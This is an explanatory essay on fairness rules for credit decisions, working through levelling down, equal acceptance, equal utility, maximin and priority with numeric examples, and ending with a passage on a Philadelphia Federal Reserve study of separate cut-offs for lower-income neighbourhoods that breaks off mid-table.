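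### Levelling down

Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off, with no gain to the other. The philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then the lender's refusal of those 328 people in B is in one way an improvement, although nobody benefits. Many people find this absurd. In a model of lending over time, Valdrighi and colleagues find that a rule aimed at equality can reduce unfairness by cutting the advantaged group's acceptance rate.

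Some evidence suggests that companies comply with equality targets in this way. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in how it delivered housing advertisements. It agreed to bring the mix of races and genders who saw each advertisement closer to the mix among the people eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system that Meta built for this. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, one with the system on and one with it off, and spent $20 on each advertisement. The system reduced the racial mismatch to under 10% in all 18 tests that measured race. It also reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost per person reached by about 12%.

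Imana and colleagues also counted the viewers in each group for one of the advertisements. In four of the six comparisons, fewer people in both groups saw it when the system was on. The tests were small, and the two copies of each advertisement went to separate audiences, where competition from other advertisers may have differed. Splitting the advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Meta could therefore have avoided the losses, but the settlement did not require it to maintain the total number of people reached.

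A regulator could try to rule out levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equal utility with a floor for each group, equal to the utility it would have without a fairness rule. In the two-group example, no pair of cut-offs meets both conditions, because B would have to stay at 42.0 points and A cannot exceed 22.5. The regulator would have to accept a gap in utility, and might then prefer a maximin rule, which makes the worse-off group's utility as high as possible.

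### Reasons to require equality anyway

Egalitarians usually value both equality and the thing that people have equal or unequal amounts of, as Gustafsson (2020) points out in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*. They can therefore say that bringing B down to 21.0 points is better in one respect but worse overall. Gustafsson argues that even for them, on one way of measuring how bad inequality is, the levelling-down objection means that equality can count for very little. In any case, this reply defends a moral view and does not justify a strict rule that makes the lender equalise no matter how much B loses.

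A more promising defence depends on why the gap matters. O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that we cannot say where principles of equality apply until we know the ways inequality can be bad. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, observes that most research on fair algorithms treats equality as a matter of how goods are distributed. A relational view is concerned with whether people can deal with each other as equals. If lenders give most mortgages and business loans to one group, its members may become the other group's landlords and employers, and can outbid it for houses. Narrowing the gap could then help group A in ways that a credit score does not record. This is plausible for mortgages when houses are in short supply, but much less so for car repair loans.

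Probably the best argument for requiring strict equality is that it also gives the lender a reason to improve outcomes in A. Suppose again that 180 of 1,000 applicants are in A. If the lender could raise A's average change by one point at no cost, perhaps through smaller instalments or help for borrowers who fall behind, it could let B's rise by a point as well and earn 7.8 more. An unconstrained lender gains nothing from this unless more borrowers repay. The model holds utilities fixed, so it can't be used to estimate how much lenders would actually do.

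The same incentive can work against A. The lender makes 200 under the rule, but it would make 328 from the 820 applicants in B if nobody in A applied. It could discourage applications from A by closing branches in A's neighbourhoods or by no longer advertising there. A regulator who imposed equal utility would also have to check who applies, because the rule covers only applicants.

### When the regulator's utilities are wrong

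The calculations above assume that the regulator knows what each outcome is worth to borrowers. In practice, people borrow for different purposes and have different alternatives, so the regulator has to guess. Ben-Porat and colleagues treat this as the main problem with such rules, and they give an example in which a wrong guess hurts the protected group:

| | Chance of repaying, first third of the group | Second third | Last third |
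|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison group | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The groups are the same size, and a default costs the lender twice what it earns on a repaid loan, so the lender breaks even when the chance of repayment is 2/3. Without regulation, it accepts one-third of the protected group and two-thirds of the comparison group. Suppose every loan is in fact worth the same to the borrower, whether or not the borrower repays. The protected group is then worse off. But the regulator believes that only repaid loans matter, and requires equal opportunity.

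By that standard, the protected group is ahead, because the lender already accepts everyone in it who would repay, compared with six-sevenths of such people in the comparison group. To equalise these shares, the lender could accept risky applicants in the comparison group or refuse some good ones in the protected group. Refusing good applicants costs the lender much less. With 300 people in each group, the protected group's loans fall from 100 to about 86, while the comparison group keeps its 200. The lender would accept risky applicants instead only if the protected group made up more than about 90% of all applicants.

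The 2019 version illustrates the opposite mistake, with the same people and a default that costs the lender 1.5 times its profit on a repaid loan. Suppose the share of future repayers who get a loan is what matters. By that measure, the group that repays with probabilities 3/4, 3/4 and 1/4 is worse off, at 86% against 100% for the other group. The regulator imposes equal acceptance rates, the lender complies by halving the worse-off group's loans, and the share of the group's repayers who get a loan falls to 43%.

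In both examples, the regulator was wrong about which group needed help. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove, given one assumption about borrowers, that the rule cannot lower a group's real utility if that group is worse off under an unconstrained lender by both the assumed and the real utilities. This holds even if the assumed utilities are otherwise wrong.

The proof uses the formula for accepting applicants. In the group that is worse off by the assumed utilities, λ is zero or negative, so the lender still accepts everyone it would accept without the constraint, and may accept more. If loans do not hurt applicants on average, the extra loans cannot lower the group's real utility.

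The paper also shows how accurate the regulator needs to be. If every assumed utility is within a factor α of the real one, the assumed and real utilities must rank the two groups in the same order whenever one group's assumed utility is more than α² times the other's. In the two-group example, an unconstrained lender gives B twice as much utility as A, which allows errors of up to a factor of about 1.4. A regulator would have more trouble with two groups whose utilities were nearly equal, because a small error could reverse their order.

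### What fails when loans can hurt

The theorem assumes that for any type of applicant, a loan is on average at least as good as a rejection. Ben-Porat and colleagues justify this by arguing that a rational person would not apply for a loan they expected to leave them worse off. They make a similar assumption in their 2019 version, although they also note that borrowers who default lose the property they bought and damage their credit history. The British payday loans make the assumption doubtful, because marginal borrowers chose to apply for them and still ended up defaulting more.

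Ben-Porat and colleagues say in their conclusion that their results would not change if some loans had negative expected utility. They are right about the first result, which assumes that the regulator's utilities are correct. The worse-off group still does at least as well as before. But the theorem about wrong utilities no longer holds, and equal acceptance rates are the counterexample.

Suppose that a default really lowers a score by 150 points, that a repaid loan raises it by 75, and that the regulator knows only the second number. If 180 of 1,000 applicants are in A, the results are as follows:

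| Assumed effect of a default | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Real average change in A | Real average change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −150 (correct) | 40% | 40% | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| −50 | 60% | 52% | +22.5 | +27.3 |
| 0 | 60% | 56% | +22.5 | +29.2 |
| +75 (as good as repaying) | 80% | 80% | +15.0 | +42.0 |

Under all of these assumptions, an unconstrained lender gives A half as much utility as B, so the regulator always correctly identifies A as the group that gains less. But under equal acceptance, shown in the last row, the regulator counts every extra loan as a gain, including the harmful ones, and A's average change is 6 points lower than without a rule.

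In the two middle rows, both groups do better than under the correct utilities. By overrating risky loans, the regulator makes it cheaper for the lender to comply by lending more to A, so the lender cuts B's loans by less. This benefit depends on A's share of applicants. If A made up only 5%, the lender would accept 80% of A at an assumed effect of −50. At an assumed effect of 0, it would accept everyone in A, causing active harm by lowering A's average score by 1.5 points.

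A regulator can avoid this harm without knowing the exact utilities. In the worse-off group, the lender tests each applicant by adding its profit to some multiple of the borrower's assumed utility. An applicant above both the lender's break-even and the borrower's assumed break-even passes, and one below both fails, so the group's cut-off lies between the two. If the borrower's assumed break-even is at or above the true one, and no higher than the lender's, every extra loan helps the borrower on average. In this example, any assumed loss between 150 and 300 points meets that condition. Overstating the damage from default is therefore safer than understating it, although the lender may then make fewer of the loans that would help A.

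Harmful loans cause a different problem when the lender is less cautious than its borrowers. The earlier lender, whose loss on a default is only 0.4 times its profit on a repaid loan, accepts everyone, and average scores change by −1.5 points in A and +34.5 in B. Suppose the regulator then imposes equal utility using the correct numbers. Unless A makes up more than about two-thirds of applicants, the lender stops making harmful loans in A, and that group's average change rises to +22.5 points.

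In B, the lender has to lower the average change by 12 points. It refuses about 23 of the 80 good applicants in every 100, but still lends to all 20 who repay with probability 0.5, because refusing them would help B and widen the gap that the lender has to close. A single cut-off no longer describes who gets a loan in B, since some of the applicants refused are safer than some of those accepted. The rule helps A a great deal here, but the regulator would need a separate ban on harmful loans to protect B.

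### More than one lender

A regulator normally applies a fairness rule to each lender separately. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) extends the equal-utility rule to a market and shows that lenders who each treat two groups equally can together produce an unequal result.

Suppose that two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of future repayers in each group, so both lenders satisfy equal opportunity. For the comparison group, they use separate prediction models whose mistakes are unrelated, so only 1% of repayers are refused by both. Neither lender has enough data on the protected group, so both buy the same model from another company and refuse the same 10% of repayers. As a result, 99% of repayers in the comparison group can get a loan, compared with 90% in the protected group. The same gap appears if the lenders' mistakes are unrelated in both groups but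 only one lender serves the protected group.

Making each lender fairer can widen the gap across the market. Gradwohl and colleagues tested this with about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, an American online lending platform. The data do not include race, so they compared people with and without a mortgage. They simulated two competing lenders and adjusted each one towards equal opportunity. When the lenders' models were trained on 100,000 loans, the market-wide gap grew in 16% to 30% of runs, depending on how the two models differed. When they were trained on only 300 loans, it grew in more than three-quarters of runs. But the gaps could be very small. In one run they report in detail, the gap rose from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points.

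These results also depend on the main model's assumption that one loan offer is as good as two. If two offers were worth twice as much as one, the gap caused by the shared model would disappear, since repayers in both groups receive the same number of offers on average. If two offers were worth more than that, the protected group would benefit more. A regulator would therefore need to know what a second offer is worth to borrowers before deciding which group benefits more from the market.

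## Raising the worse-off group's utility without requiring equality

Requiring equal utility can greatly reduce group B's utility without raising group A's. A regulator who wants to help A can leave B alone and raise A's utility directly. Liu and colleagues propose a rule of this kind. In the two-group example, it gives A the best result that any cut-off can achieve, leaves B's result unchanged and costs the lender about 5% of its profit. Someone might still prefer equal acceptance rates, because this rule leaves them unequal, at 60% and 80%, and requires the regulator to know which loans help their borrowers.

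### A cut-off chosen for the borrowers' benefit

Under this outcome-based rule, the lender sets A's cut-off to

maximise A's average gain, subject to (highest possible profit − actual profit) ≤ cap.

The cap is the most profit the lender has to give up. Liu and colleagues prove that the solution is an ordinary cut-off, and that A's acceptance rate is the lower of the rate that is best for A and the highest rate the lender can afford under the cap.

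In the two-group example, accepting the 20 people per 100 in A who repay with probability 0.7 costs the lender 0.1 per applicant in A and raises the group's average from 21.0 to 22.5 points. With a cap of 0.05, the lender could accept only half of them, and A's average would be 21.75. With a cap of 0.4, the lender could accept 80% of A but would stop at 60%, because the next loans would lower the average.

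The table compares the rules when 180 of 1,000 applicants are in A.

| Rule | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Average change in A | Average change in B | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 40% | 80% | +21.0 | +42.0 | 364 |
| Equal acceptance | 80% | 80% | +15.0 | +42.0 | 292 |
| Equal utility | 40% | 40% | +21.0 | +21.0 | 200 |
| Outcome-based, cap of 0.1 per applicant in A | 60% | 80% | +22.5 | +42.0 | 346 |

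The outcome-based rule is better than equal utility for A, for B and for the lender. If A made up less than an eighth of applicants, A would get 22.5 points under either rule, but B would still do much better under the outcome-based one. However, the outcome-based rule only reduces the utility gap from 21.0 points to 19.5, so it will not satisfy anyone who objects to the gap itself.

The outcome-based rule can also reduce lending. When a default costs the lender only 0.4 times its profit on a repaid loan, as in the earlier example, the lender accepts everyone. Under the rule, it would stop lending to the 40 people per 100 in A who lose points on average. This would raise A's average change from −1.5 to +22.5 points and cost the lender 0.064 per applicant in A. The lender would keep making harmful loans in B unless the regulator applied the same rule there, which would raise B's average change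 from 34.5 to 42.0 points and cost the lender another 0.06 per applicant in B.

Liu and colleagues accept that how well the rule works depends on how accurately the regulator models the effect of loans on borrowers. Suppose the regulator wrongly believes that a default does no harm. Every loan then appears to help, and only the cap limits lending. With a cap of 0.4, the lender accepts 80% of A and the average falls to 15.0 points, as it does under equal acceptance. With a cap of 0.1, it accepts 60%. A tight cap therefore protects borrowers from the regulator's mistakes when the lender is more cautious than they are.

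### The choices behind a fairness rule

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, break every group fairness rule into four choices. A regulator has to decide how good each outcome is for the people affected, which groups to compare, which people within those groups have an equal claim to benefit, and what pattern the benefits should follow. Under equal acceptance, every applicant has the same claim. Under equal opportunity, only people who would repay have a claim, so the rule ignores what happens to those who default. Both rules use equality as the pattern, but it is only one of the four that Baumann and colleagues set out:

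- **Equality:** both groups have the same utility.
- **Maximin:** the utility of the worse-off group is as high as possible.
- **Priority:** the sum *k* × (worse-off group's utility) + (better-off group's utility) is as high as possible, where *k* is greater than 1.
- **Sufficiency:** both groups reach a minimum utility *t*.

In the two-group example, maximin and priority lead to the same cut-offs if we ignore the lender's profit. Group A does best at 60% and group B at 80%, and lending to one group doesn't reduce lending to the other. The lender can therefore give both groups their best outcome, whatever the value of *k*.

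The patterns differ when loans are scarce. Suppose that 100 people from each group apply, and the lender can make only 100 loans. Of the 200 applicants, 120 repay with probability 0.9, and 40 of those are in A. A regulator who gives A some priority would have the lender accept those 40 and 60 of the other 80, who are in B. The average is then 21.0 points in A and 31.5 in B. To help A further, the lender must take a loan worth 52.5 points from someone in B and give it to someone in A who gains 7.5. This is an improvement only if *k* is above 7.

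Under maximin, or with *k* above 7, the lender keeps moving loans until both groups average about 22.3 points, a gain of 1.3 points per applicant for A and a loss of 9.2 for B. Equal acceptance gives each group 50 loans, and the averages are then 21.75 in A and 26.25 in B. It doesn't harm A here, because the shortage of loans keeps the common rate at 50%, below the level at which A's average starts to fall.

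What sufficiency requires of the lender depends entirely on the minimum, *t*. If *t* is 20 points, the unconstrained lender already complies. If it is 22, the lender has to accept about 53% of A, and if it is 25, no cut-off is enough. A minimum is easiest to defend where something important changes at that level, as when a patient needs a whole pill and half a pill does nothing. In lending, a credit score of 620 might be such a level, since some lenders have used it as their cut-off for ordinary loans, but nothing similar changes at an average gain of 22 points.

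### Weighting welfare by how badly off people are

Priority as written above uses one fixed weight for a whole group. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, use a formula in which the weight changes gradually with a person's utility. If person *i* has utility *u*ᵢ, total welfare is

W = sum over all people of *u*ᵢ^(1 − α)/(1 − α),

or the sum of log(*u*ᵢ) when α is 1. The parameter α (alpha) expresses concern about inequality. A small gain counts in proportion to 1/*u*^α, so if one person has half the utility of another, an extra point for that person counts twice as much when α is 1 and four times as much when α is 2. When α is 0, only the total matters. As α grows without limit, the formula approaches maximin.

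Chen and colleagues model the selection of a fixed number of people, for example for job interviews or mortgages. Each person has a baseline utility and a benefit from being selected, which can be negative. The best policy is to select the people whose selection would add the most to W. Chen and colleagues then look for the value of α, if there is one, at which this policy gives both groups the same acceptance rate.

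The first scenario resembles job interviews. Benefits are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.0 in the protected group and from 0.5 to 1.5 in the other group, which also has a higher baseline. If 60% of all applicants are selected, equal acceptance is the best policy when α is 0.833. With a higher α, the protected group should have the higher acceptance rate. The most widely defended value of α is 1, and at that value equal acceptance does slightly too little for the protected group.

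The third scenario is modelled on mortgages. Benefits in the protected group now range from −0.5 to 1.0, so acceptance would harm a third of its members, while everyone in the other group would gain at least 0.5. When 80% of all applicants are selected, no value of α equalizes the acceptance rates, because the lender would have to accept people in the protected group whom the loan would hurt. The protected group's rate never exceeds two-thirds, and since that group makes up a third of the population, the other group's rate is at least 87%.

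Chen and colleagues state more generally that their criterion never leads to harmful choices, but this holds only if enough people would benefit from a loan. In the mortgage scenario, about 89% of the population would benefit. If the lender had to accept 95%, some of those accepted would be harmed at any value of α. A fixed number of loans is a reasonable assumption for a lender with limited funds, but a regulator should not make that number a quota.

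Choosing the zero point of the utility scale is a harder problem. The formula works only with positive utilities, so Chen and colleagues suggest adding a constant to everyone's utility where necessary, but the choice of constant can change which group should get a loan. Suppose that people in A have a credit score of 550 and people in B have 700, and the lender must choose between an expected gain of 7.5 points in A and one of 52.5 in B. If utility is the score itself, the loan should go to A only if α is above about 7.2. If utility is instead the number of points above 300, the lowest possible FICO score, that threshold falls to about 3.8. A regulator setting a value of α would therefore also have to fix the scale.

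### Lost profit

In the two-group example, the lender keeps 95% of its maximum profit under the outcome-based rule and 55% under equal utility. Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in 1,000 German credit applications, with women and men as the two groups. The lender could satisfy maximin with a separate cut-off for each group and keep about 98% of its maximum profit, but it had to give up more than a quarter of that maximum to remove the utility gap completely.

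The 98% figure depends on the utilities. Gupta and colleagues count a repaid loan as 10 for the borrower and a default as −5. Rejection is −1 for people who would have repaid and 0 for those who would have defaulted. The borrower therefore breaks even at a repayment probability of about 31%. They set the lender's loss on a default at only 1% of the loan, so a lender that earns more than about 2.2% of the loan in interest breaks even at a lower probability than the borrower. Such a lender helps the worse-off group by refusing some risky applicants, and probably loses little by doing so. If defaults were costly to the lender, as in the two-group example, it would have to make unprofitable loans to help the group.

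The repayment estimates were also weak. The model Gupta and colleagues used was right about 98% of the applicants it was trained on, but only 72% of new ones. Their percentages are therefore more useful for illustrating the difference between the two patterns than for predicting what a German bank would lose.

Lost profit can also hurt borrowers if it discourages lenders from improving their methods. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that rules requiring equal impact can leave everyone worse off, including the protected group, because firms have less reason to invest in accurate predictions.

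### Different decisions for people of equal risk

If the lender gives up profit only to help group A, it may accept someone in A and refuse someone in B who is just as likely to repay. This does not happen in the two-group example, where nobody in B repays with probability 0.7, so a single cut-off of 0.7 gives the right result in both groups. But if 10 of every 100 people in B did repay with that probability, the lender would still refuse them unless the regulator extended the rule to B. B has 820 applicants, so extending the rule would add 82 unprofitable loans and cost the lender 41, on top of the 18 it already gives up for A.

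When loans affect both groups in the same way, the borrower's break-even point is the same for everyone, and a single cut-off there is best for both groups. Separate cut-offs then only limit the lender's costs. If default costs one group more, as in the mortgage example with the bigger discount on repossessed homes, separate cut-offs have a different justification. Two people with the same chance of repaying should then sometimes get different decisions, which could look like ordinary discrimination.

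Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that this kind of unequal treatment is hard to avoid. If a lender wants the highest profit for a given level of group fairness and can use any rule, the best rule is always a cut-off on the repayment probability, set separately for each group. The theorem covers fairness measured by equality, maximin and several other patterns.

Some of these cut-offs work in reverse: the lender accepts people below the cut-off and refuses those above it. In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, the lender gains 1 on a success and loses 0.5 on a failure, while the applicant gains or loses 1. The lender therefore breaks even when the probability of success is a third, and the applicant when it is a half. Once the permitted utility gap between the groups falls below 0.18, the most profitable rule accepts the riskier people in the better-off group and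 refuses the safer ones. By this point the lender already accepts everyone in that group, including people who can expect to lose, and it narrows the gap further by refusing those who would gain most.

This cannot happen under maximin if safer loans are better for both lender and borrower. The lender never has a reason to reduce anyone's utility, so within each group it accepts the safest applicants first. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also identifies cases where a constraint meant to improve fairness makes some subgroups significantly worse off.

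Hiding applicants' group membership from the lender's software may not produce equal treatment either. Wilms and Heitz examined another team's program, designed to predict people's incomes while balancing accuracy against equal acceptance. It had no access to group membership, yet it learned to apply a lower cut-off to one group than to the other, apparently by using features that differed between them.

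Another option is a lottery near the cut-off, in which an applicant's chance of a loan rises smoothly with the repayment probability instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Applicants of equal risk then have equal chances, though not always the same outcome. Gupta and colleagues tested such lotteries on five datasets, two of them synthetic. For a lender using the same rule for everyone, lotteries often made it much cheaper to reduce the utility gap, but under maximin they made almost no difference. A regulator who chooses maximin instead of requiring equal utility therefore has little reason to introduce a lottery.

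### Gains that miss the worst-off people

Maximin here applies to group averages, so it does not necessarily help the most disadvantaged individuals. Under the outcome-based rule, the people in A who gain are those who repay with probability 0.7. The 40 people per 100 with a lower chance of repaying still get nothing.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, point out that theories of justice are mostly about individuals. They argue that comparing groups is useful instead for checking whether departures from the ideal fall unfairly on one group. A bank that granted loans by tossing a coin would pass this check, although its decisions would make little sense for individual applicants. For maximin, they suggest measuring the expected utility of the worst-off 5% of individuals, to avoid basing a policy on one extreme case.

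In the two-group example, the result depends on when we measure utility. Before anyone repays or defaults, the worst-off 5% in A are rejected applicants with a utility of zero, and raising the acceptance rate from 40% to 60% doesn't improve that. After the loans end, the worst-off are those who defaulted. At 40% acceptance, 4 people per 100 default on average, so the worst-off five have an average change of −120 points. At 60%, 10 people default and the average change is −150. Without any loans it would be zero, so a regulator who applied maximin to final outcomes would ban lending.

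Expected utility is the more sensible basis for choosing a cut-off, since some defaults are unavoidable if anyone borrows. But the calculation shows that a cut-off can do little for the worst-off people. Making default less harmful would help those who borrow and then default, while people who should not borrow at all need a different kind of help.

### The case for equal acceptance

Baumann and colleagues construct an argument for equal acceptance and then show where it fails. In their example, a hospital has a new cancer drug that causes serious side effects in some patients, and minority patients are more likely to have them. The hospital treats only people with a better than 50% chance of avoiding side effects, so it treats fewer minority patients. One could object that a person's risk of side effects doesn't affect how much they deserve to live without cancer, and conclude that both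 groups should have the same chance of treatment.

Now suppose that a year of untreated cancer counts as −0.4, a cure without side effects as 0, and a cure with side effects as −0.8. The patient's break-even is then also 50%. To equalise the rates, the hospital would have to treat minority patients who can expect the drug to leave them worse off, refuse majority patients who would benefit, or both. The premise about what patients deserve may be right, but it supports an equal claim to benefit, and some of these patients can't expect to benefit from the drug.

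Another argument for equal acceptance rates is based on equal standing. Credit is part of ordinary economic life, and a group whose members are refused twice as often may reasonably feel that lenders treat them as second-class customers. On this view, access to credit has value apart from its effect on a borrower's finances. In the two-group example, raising A's acceptance rate from 60% to 80% lowers its average score by 7.5 points. To justify equal acceptance, each of the 20 extra acceptances per 100 would have to be worth at least 37.5 points, half the gain from repaying a loan, apart from its effect on credit scores. A defender could reply that the value lies in the equal rates, which benefit everyone in A, including people whose own loan decision does not change.

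The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, did not think it was enough by itself. As Hertweck and colleagues note, he put fair equality of opportunity first and applied maximin only among the arrangements that satisfied it. A regulator who followed him would have to rule out unfair access before trying to maximise the worse-off group's utility. This does not show that fair access to loans means equal acceptance rates, because Rawls's principle concerns jobs and public offices.

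The practical argument for equal acceptance is that regulators can check it by counting. Utilities are much harder to establish, as Gupta and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge. Even repayment estimates can be wrong and difficult to fix. In their audit of an American online lender, Coots and colleagues found errors that appeared to favour black borrowers and men. The lender could have corrected them by including race and gender in its risk model, but this would have violated fair lending laws.

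Lenders might also use concern for borrowers as an excuse to refuse them. A lender can always claim that a loan would have been bad for the applicant, but the applicant knows what the money is for and evidently disagrees. In the South African experiment, applicants whom loan officers had turned down did better on average if they then got a loan.

These are good reasons to be unsure about utilities, but they do not by themselves justify equal acceptance. Equal acceptance also assumes something about utilities, that defaulting is as good for the borrower as repaying, and the British payday loans cast doubt on this. A more cautious response to uncertainty would be to lower the cut-off slightly for a random selection of applicants, as the South African lender did, and see how they fare.

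When a lender underestimates the protected group, equal acceptance can help that group, but the outcome-based rule can help it more. In the earlier example, where the lender mistook half of A's best applicants for people who repay with probability 0.7, equal acceptance raised A's average from 10.5 to 15.0 points. Under the outcome-based rule with a cap of 0.1, the lender would accept half of the 40 people who appeared to repay with probability 0.7. Some of them would be better risks than the lender thought, and A's average would rise to about 16.5.

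One compromise is to require equal acceptance only among people who can expect to gain from a loan. In the two-group example, there are 60 such people per 100 in A and 80 per 100 in B. An unconstrained lender accepts two-thirds of them in A and all of them in B, while a lender under the outcome-based rule accepts all of them in both groups. The outcome-based rule meets the argument about equal claims, because nobody who can expect to gain is refused. It will not satisfy someone who thinks that past discrimination is why fewer people in A can expect to gain, and that a lender should not be allowed to take that result as given.

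## A Federal Reserve study of separate cut-offs for lower-income neighbourhoods

In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (2022), Meursault, Moulton and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia used real American credit records to simulate separate cut-offs. They lowered the cut-off in lower-income neighbourhoods until people who would repay had the same chance of a loan there as elsewhere. This closed a gap of about six percentage points and cost the simulated lender 0.6% of its profit, but it also led to more defaults in those neighbourhoods. This rule, known as equal opportunity, does not equalise acceptance rates or how much the two groups gain from borrowing. The *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* published the study in June 2025, but the figures below come from the 2022 working paper.

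### The data and the simulated lender

The records come from the Consumer Credit Panel, a 5% random sample of Americans with a credit file at Equifax, a national credit bureau. Meursault and colleagues followed one in every hundred people in the panel from 2000 to 2021. The records do not include race, gender or income, but they include each person's census tract, a small area used for official statistics. A tract counts as low- or moderate-income (LMI) if its median income is below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area, or for the state if it lies outside one. US bank regulators use the same definition. About a fifth of the records are from LMI tracts. Some residents of these tracts have high incomes, and many poor people live elsewhere, so the protected group is defined by where people live and only roughly matches poor people.

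In this study, a person defaults if they fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years. The sample excludes people who were already that far behind. They account for 22% of the records in LMI areas and 12% elsewhere. Among people who were up to date with their payments, 14.0% in LMI areas and 7.8% elsewhere went on to default.

The study used two models to predict who would repay. Logistic regression adds up a weighted score for each fact in the credit file, much as traditional credit scores do. XGBoost, a machine-learning method, builds many small decision trees, each focusing on the cases that earlier trees predicted badly. Neither model used the person's neighbourhood. The study trained each model on two years of data and tested it on a later two-year period, in eight rounds covering 2004 to 2019.

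The simulated lender ranks everyone by predicted repayment, from 0 to 100, and accepts people above a cut-off. It earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, like the lender in the two-group example. Meursault and colleagues note that a lender may need six good accounts to cover the loss from one default on ordinary credit cards, and about three on cards for riskier customers.

The simulation estimates how rejected people would have fared by assuming that anyone who defaults on an existing account would also have defaulted on the new loan. This assumption, which Liu and colleagues also made in their credit-score experiment, probably overstates the harm from lending to riskier people.

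### How the study sets two cut-offs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the single cut-off that earns the lender the most across all neighbourhoods.
2. Work out what share of future repayers this cut-off accepts in each type of neighbourhood.
3. Keep the cut-off for other areas where it is, and lower the one for LMI areas until the two shares are as close as possible.
4. Apply both cut-offs to the later test period.

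In the 2014 and 2015 data, 91% of future repayers in other areas and 85% in LMI areas passed the single cut-off. With the lower cut-off for LMI areas, about 91% passed there too. Meursault and colleagues also tested lowering the LMI cut-off by only a third or two-thirds as much.

The third step differs from the method of Hardt and colleagues, who would choose the most profitable pair of cut-offs that equalises the shares. That would slightly raise the cut-off in other areas. Meursault and colleagues described this version in slides from September 2022, but in the paper they keep the other cut-off fixed so that nobody outside LMI areas loses access. This rules out levelling down and prevents the kind of harm in the earlier example, where a lender met equal opportunity by refusing good applicants in the protected group.

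The cut-offs are percentiles of the models' own predictions, so they do not translate directly into points on a commercial credit score. The Philadelphia Fed's *In Consumer Credit Markets, Can Fairness and Profits Rise Simultaneously?* describes lowering the cut-off from 700 to 650, and American Banker's *Would using location data in AI-based credit models improve fairness?* describes lowering it from 650 to 620. Both are illustrations, not results of the study.

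The Philadelphia Fed summary also describes the aim as treating people with a similar probability of repaying the same way, wherever they live. A single cut-off already does that for people with the same predicted probability. Separate cut-offs can give those people different decisions, to equalise the share of eventual repayers in each group who get a loan.

Acceptance rates remain unequal even if the lender accepts 91% of future repayers in both kinds of area. It then accepts roughly 86% of all residents in other areas and 82% in LMI areas, because more LMI residents go on to default. To equalise acceptance as well, it would have to accept about four more people per 100 in LMI areas, all of them riskier than those it already accepts.

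### Extra good loans and extra defaults

Meursault and colleagues report how many LMI residents get a loan and repay it, and how many default, but one of these results does not fit the rest of the paper.

| Per 100 LMI residents | Single cut-off | Separate cut-offs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and default, as published | 2.3 | 4.1 | +1.8 |
| Accepted and repay, as published | 58.6 | 68.2 | +9.6 |
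| Accepted and repay, as implied by access rates of 85% and 91% | 73.1 | 78.3 | +5.2 |

About 86 of every 100 LMI residents repay, so 9.6 more good loans would raise the share of repayers accepted by about 11 percentage points, nearly twice the gap that the lender had to close. The published changes would also increase the lender's profit by 2.4 per 100 LMI residents (9.6 − 4 × 1.8), but the paper reports a loss. With 5.2 more good loans, the lender would lose 2.0 per 100 LMI residents, or about 0.5% of its total profit, which is close to the 0.6% in the paper. The published increase in defaults is therefore plausible, and the true increase in good loans is probably nearer 5 than 10.

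By both the published and the corrected figures, the number of LMI residents who get a loan and default rises by nearly 80%. About 84% of the newly accepted borrowers repay by the published figures, and about 74% by the corrected ones. Both rates are above two-thirds, the repayment rate at which a borrower breaks even in the credit-score experiment. With the score changes assumed in that experiment, the corrected figures give LMI residents an average gain of 1.2 points. Their average score would fall only if a default lowered a borrower's score by more than about 2.9 times the amount a repaid loan raised it.

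Even so, the newly accepted people with the lowest scores are riskier than the average newly accepted person. Some of them may be below the break-even point, in which case a smaller reduction in the cut-off would have helped the group more. Repayment rates for each step down in the cut-off would show how far to lower it, but the study does not report them.

### How the study counts winners and losers

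Meursault and colleagues count people who get a loan and repay it as winners, and people who get one and default as losers. Anyone refused a loan they would have repaid is also a loser, while someone refused a loan they would have defaulted on is neither. A default can lead to aggressive debt collection, court action and a much lower credit score, which makes it harder to borrow again, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*. Some earlier research on machine learning in lending had counted everyone whose credit score rose as a winner.

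The paper concludes that many more people gain than lose from the lower cut-off. This is probably right, but it only counts people, and one default may do more harm than one repaid loan does good. In an invented example from the paper, a lender serving a group of 100 people starts with a cut-off of 60 and makes 40 loans that borrowers repay and 10 that end in default. Lowering the cut-off to 40 raises these numbers to 50 repaid loans and 20 defaults. The share of future repayers who get a loan rises from 67% to 83%, so the group is much better off by the study's measure of access, but its average gain in credit-score points falls by half, from 15.0 to 7.5.

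In their legal discussion, Meursault and colleagues argue that separate cut-offs leave neither group worse off. This is true of acceptance rates, but the study does not show it for borrowers' welfare, which they say it does not fully assess. They also acknowledge that someone who gets a loan on much worse terms may not benefit. The simulation cannot test this because its loan has no interest rate.

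### How far better prediction pays for the lower cut-off

The next table compares three combinations of model and cut-off, on a scale where the highest profit is 1,000.

| Model and cut-offs | Gap in the share of repayers accepted | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one cut-off | 7 percentage points | Just under 990 |
| XGBoost, one cut-off | About 6 percentage points | 1,000 |
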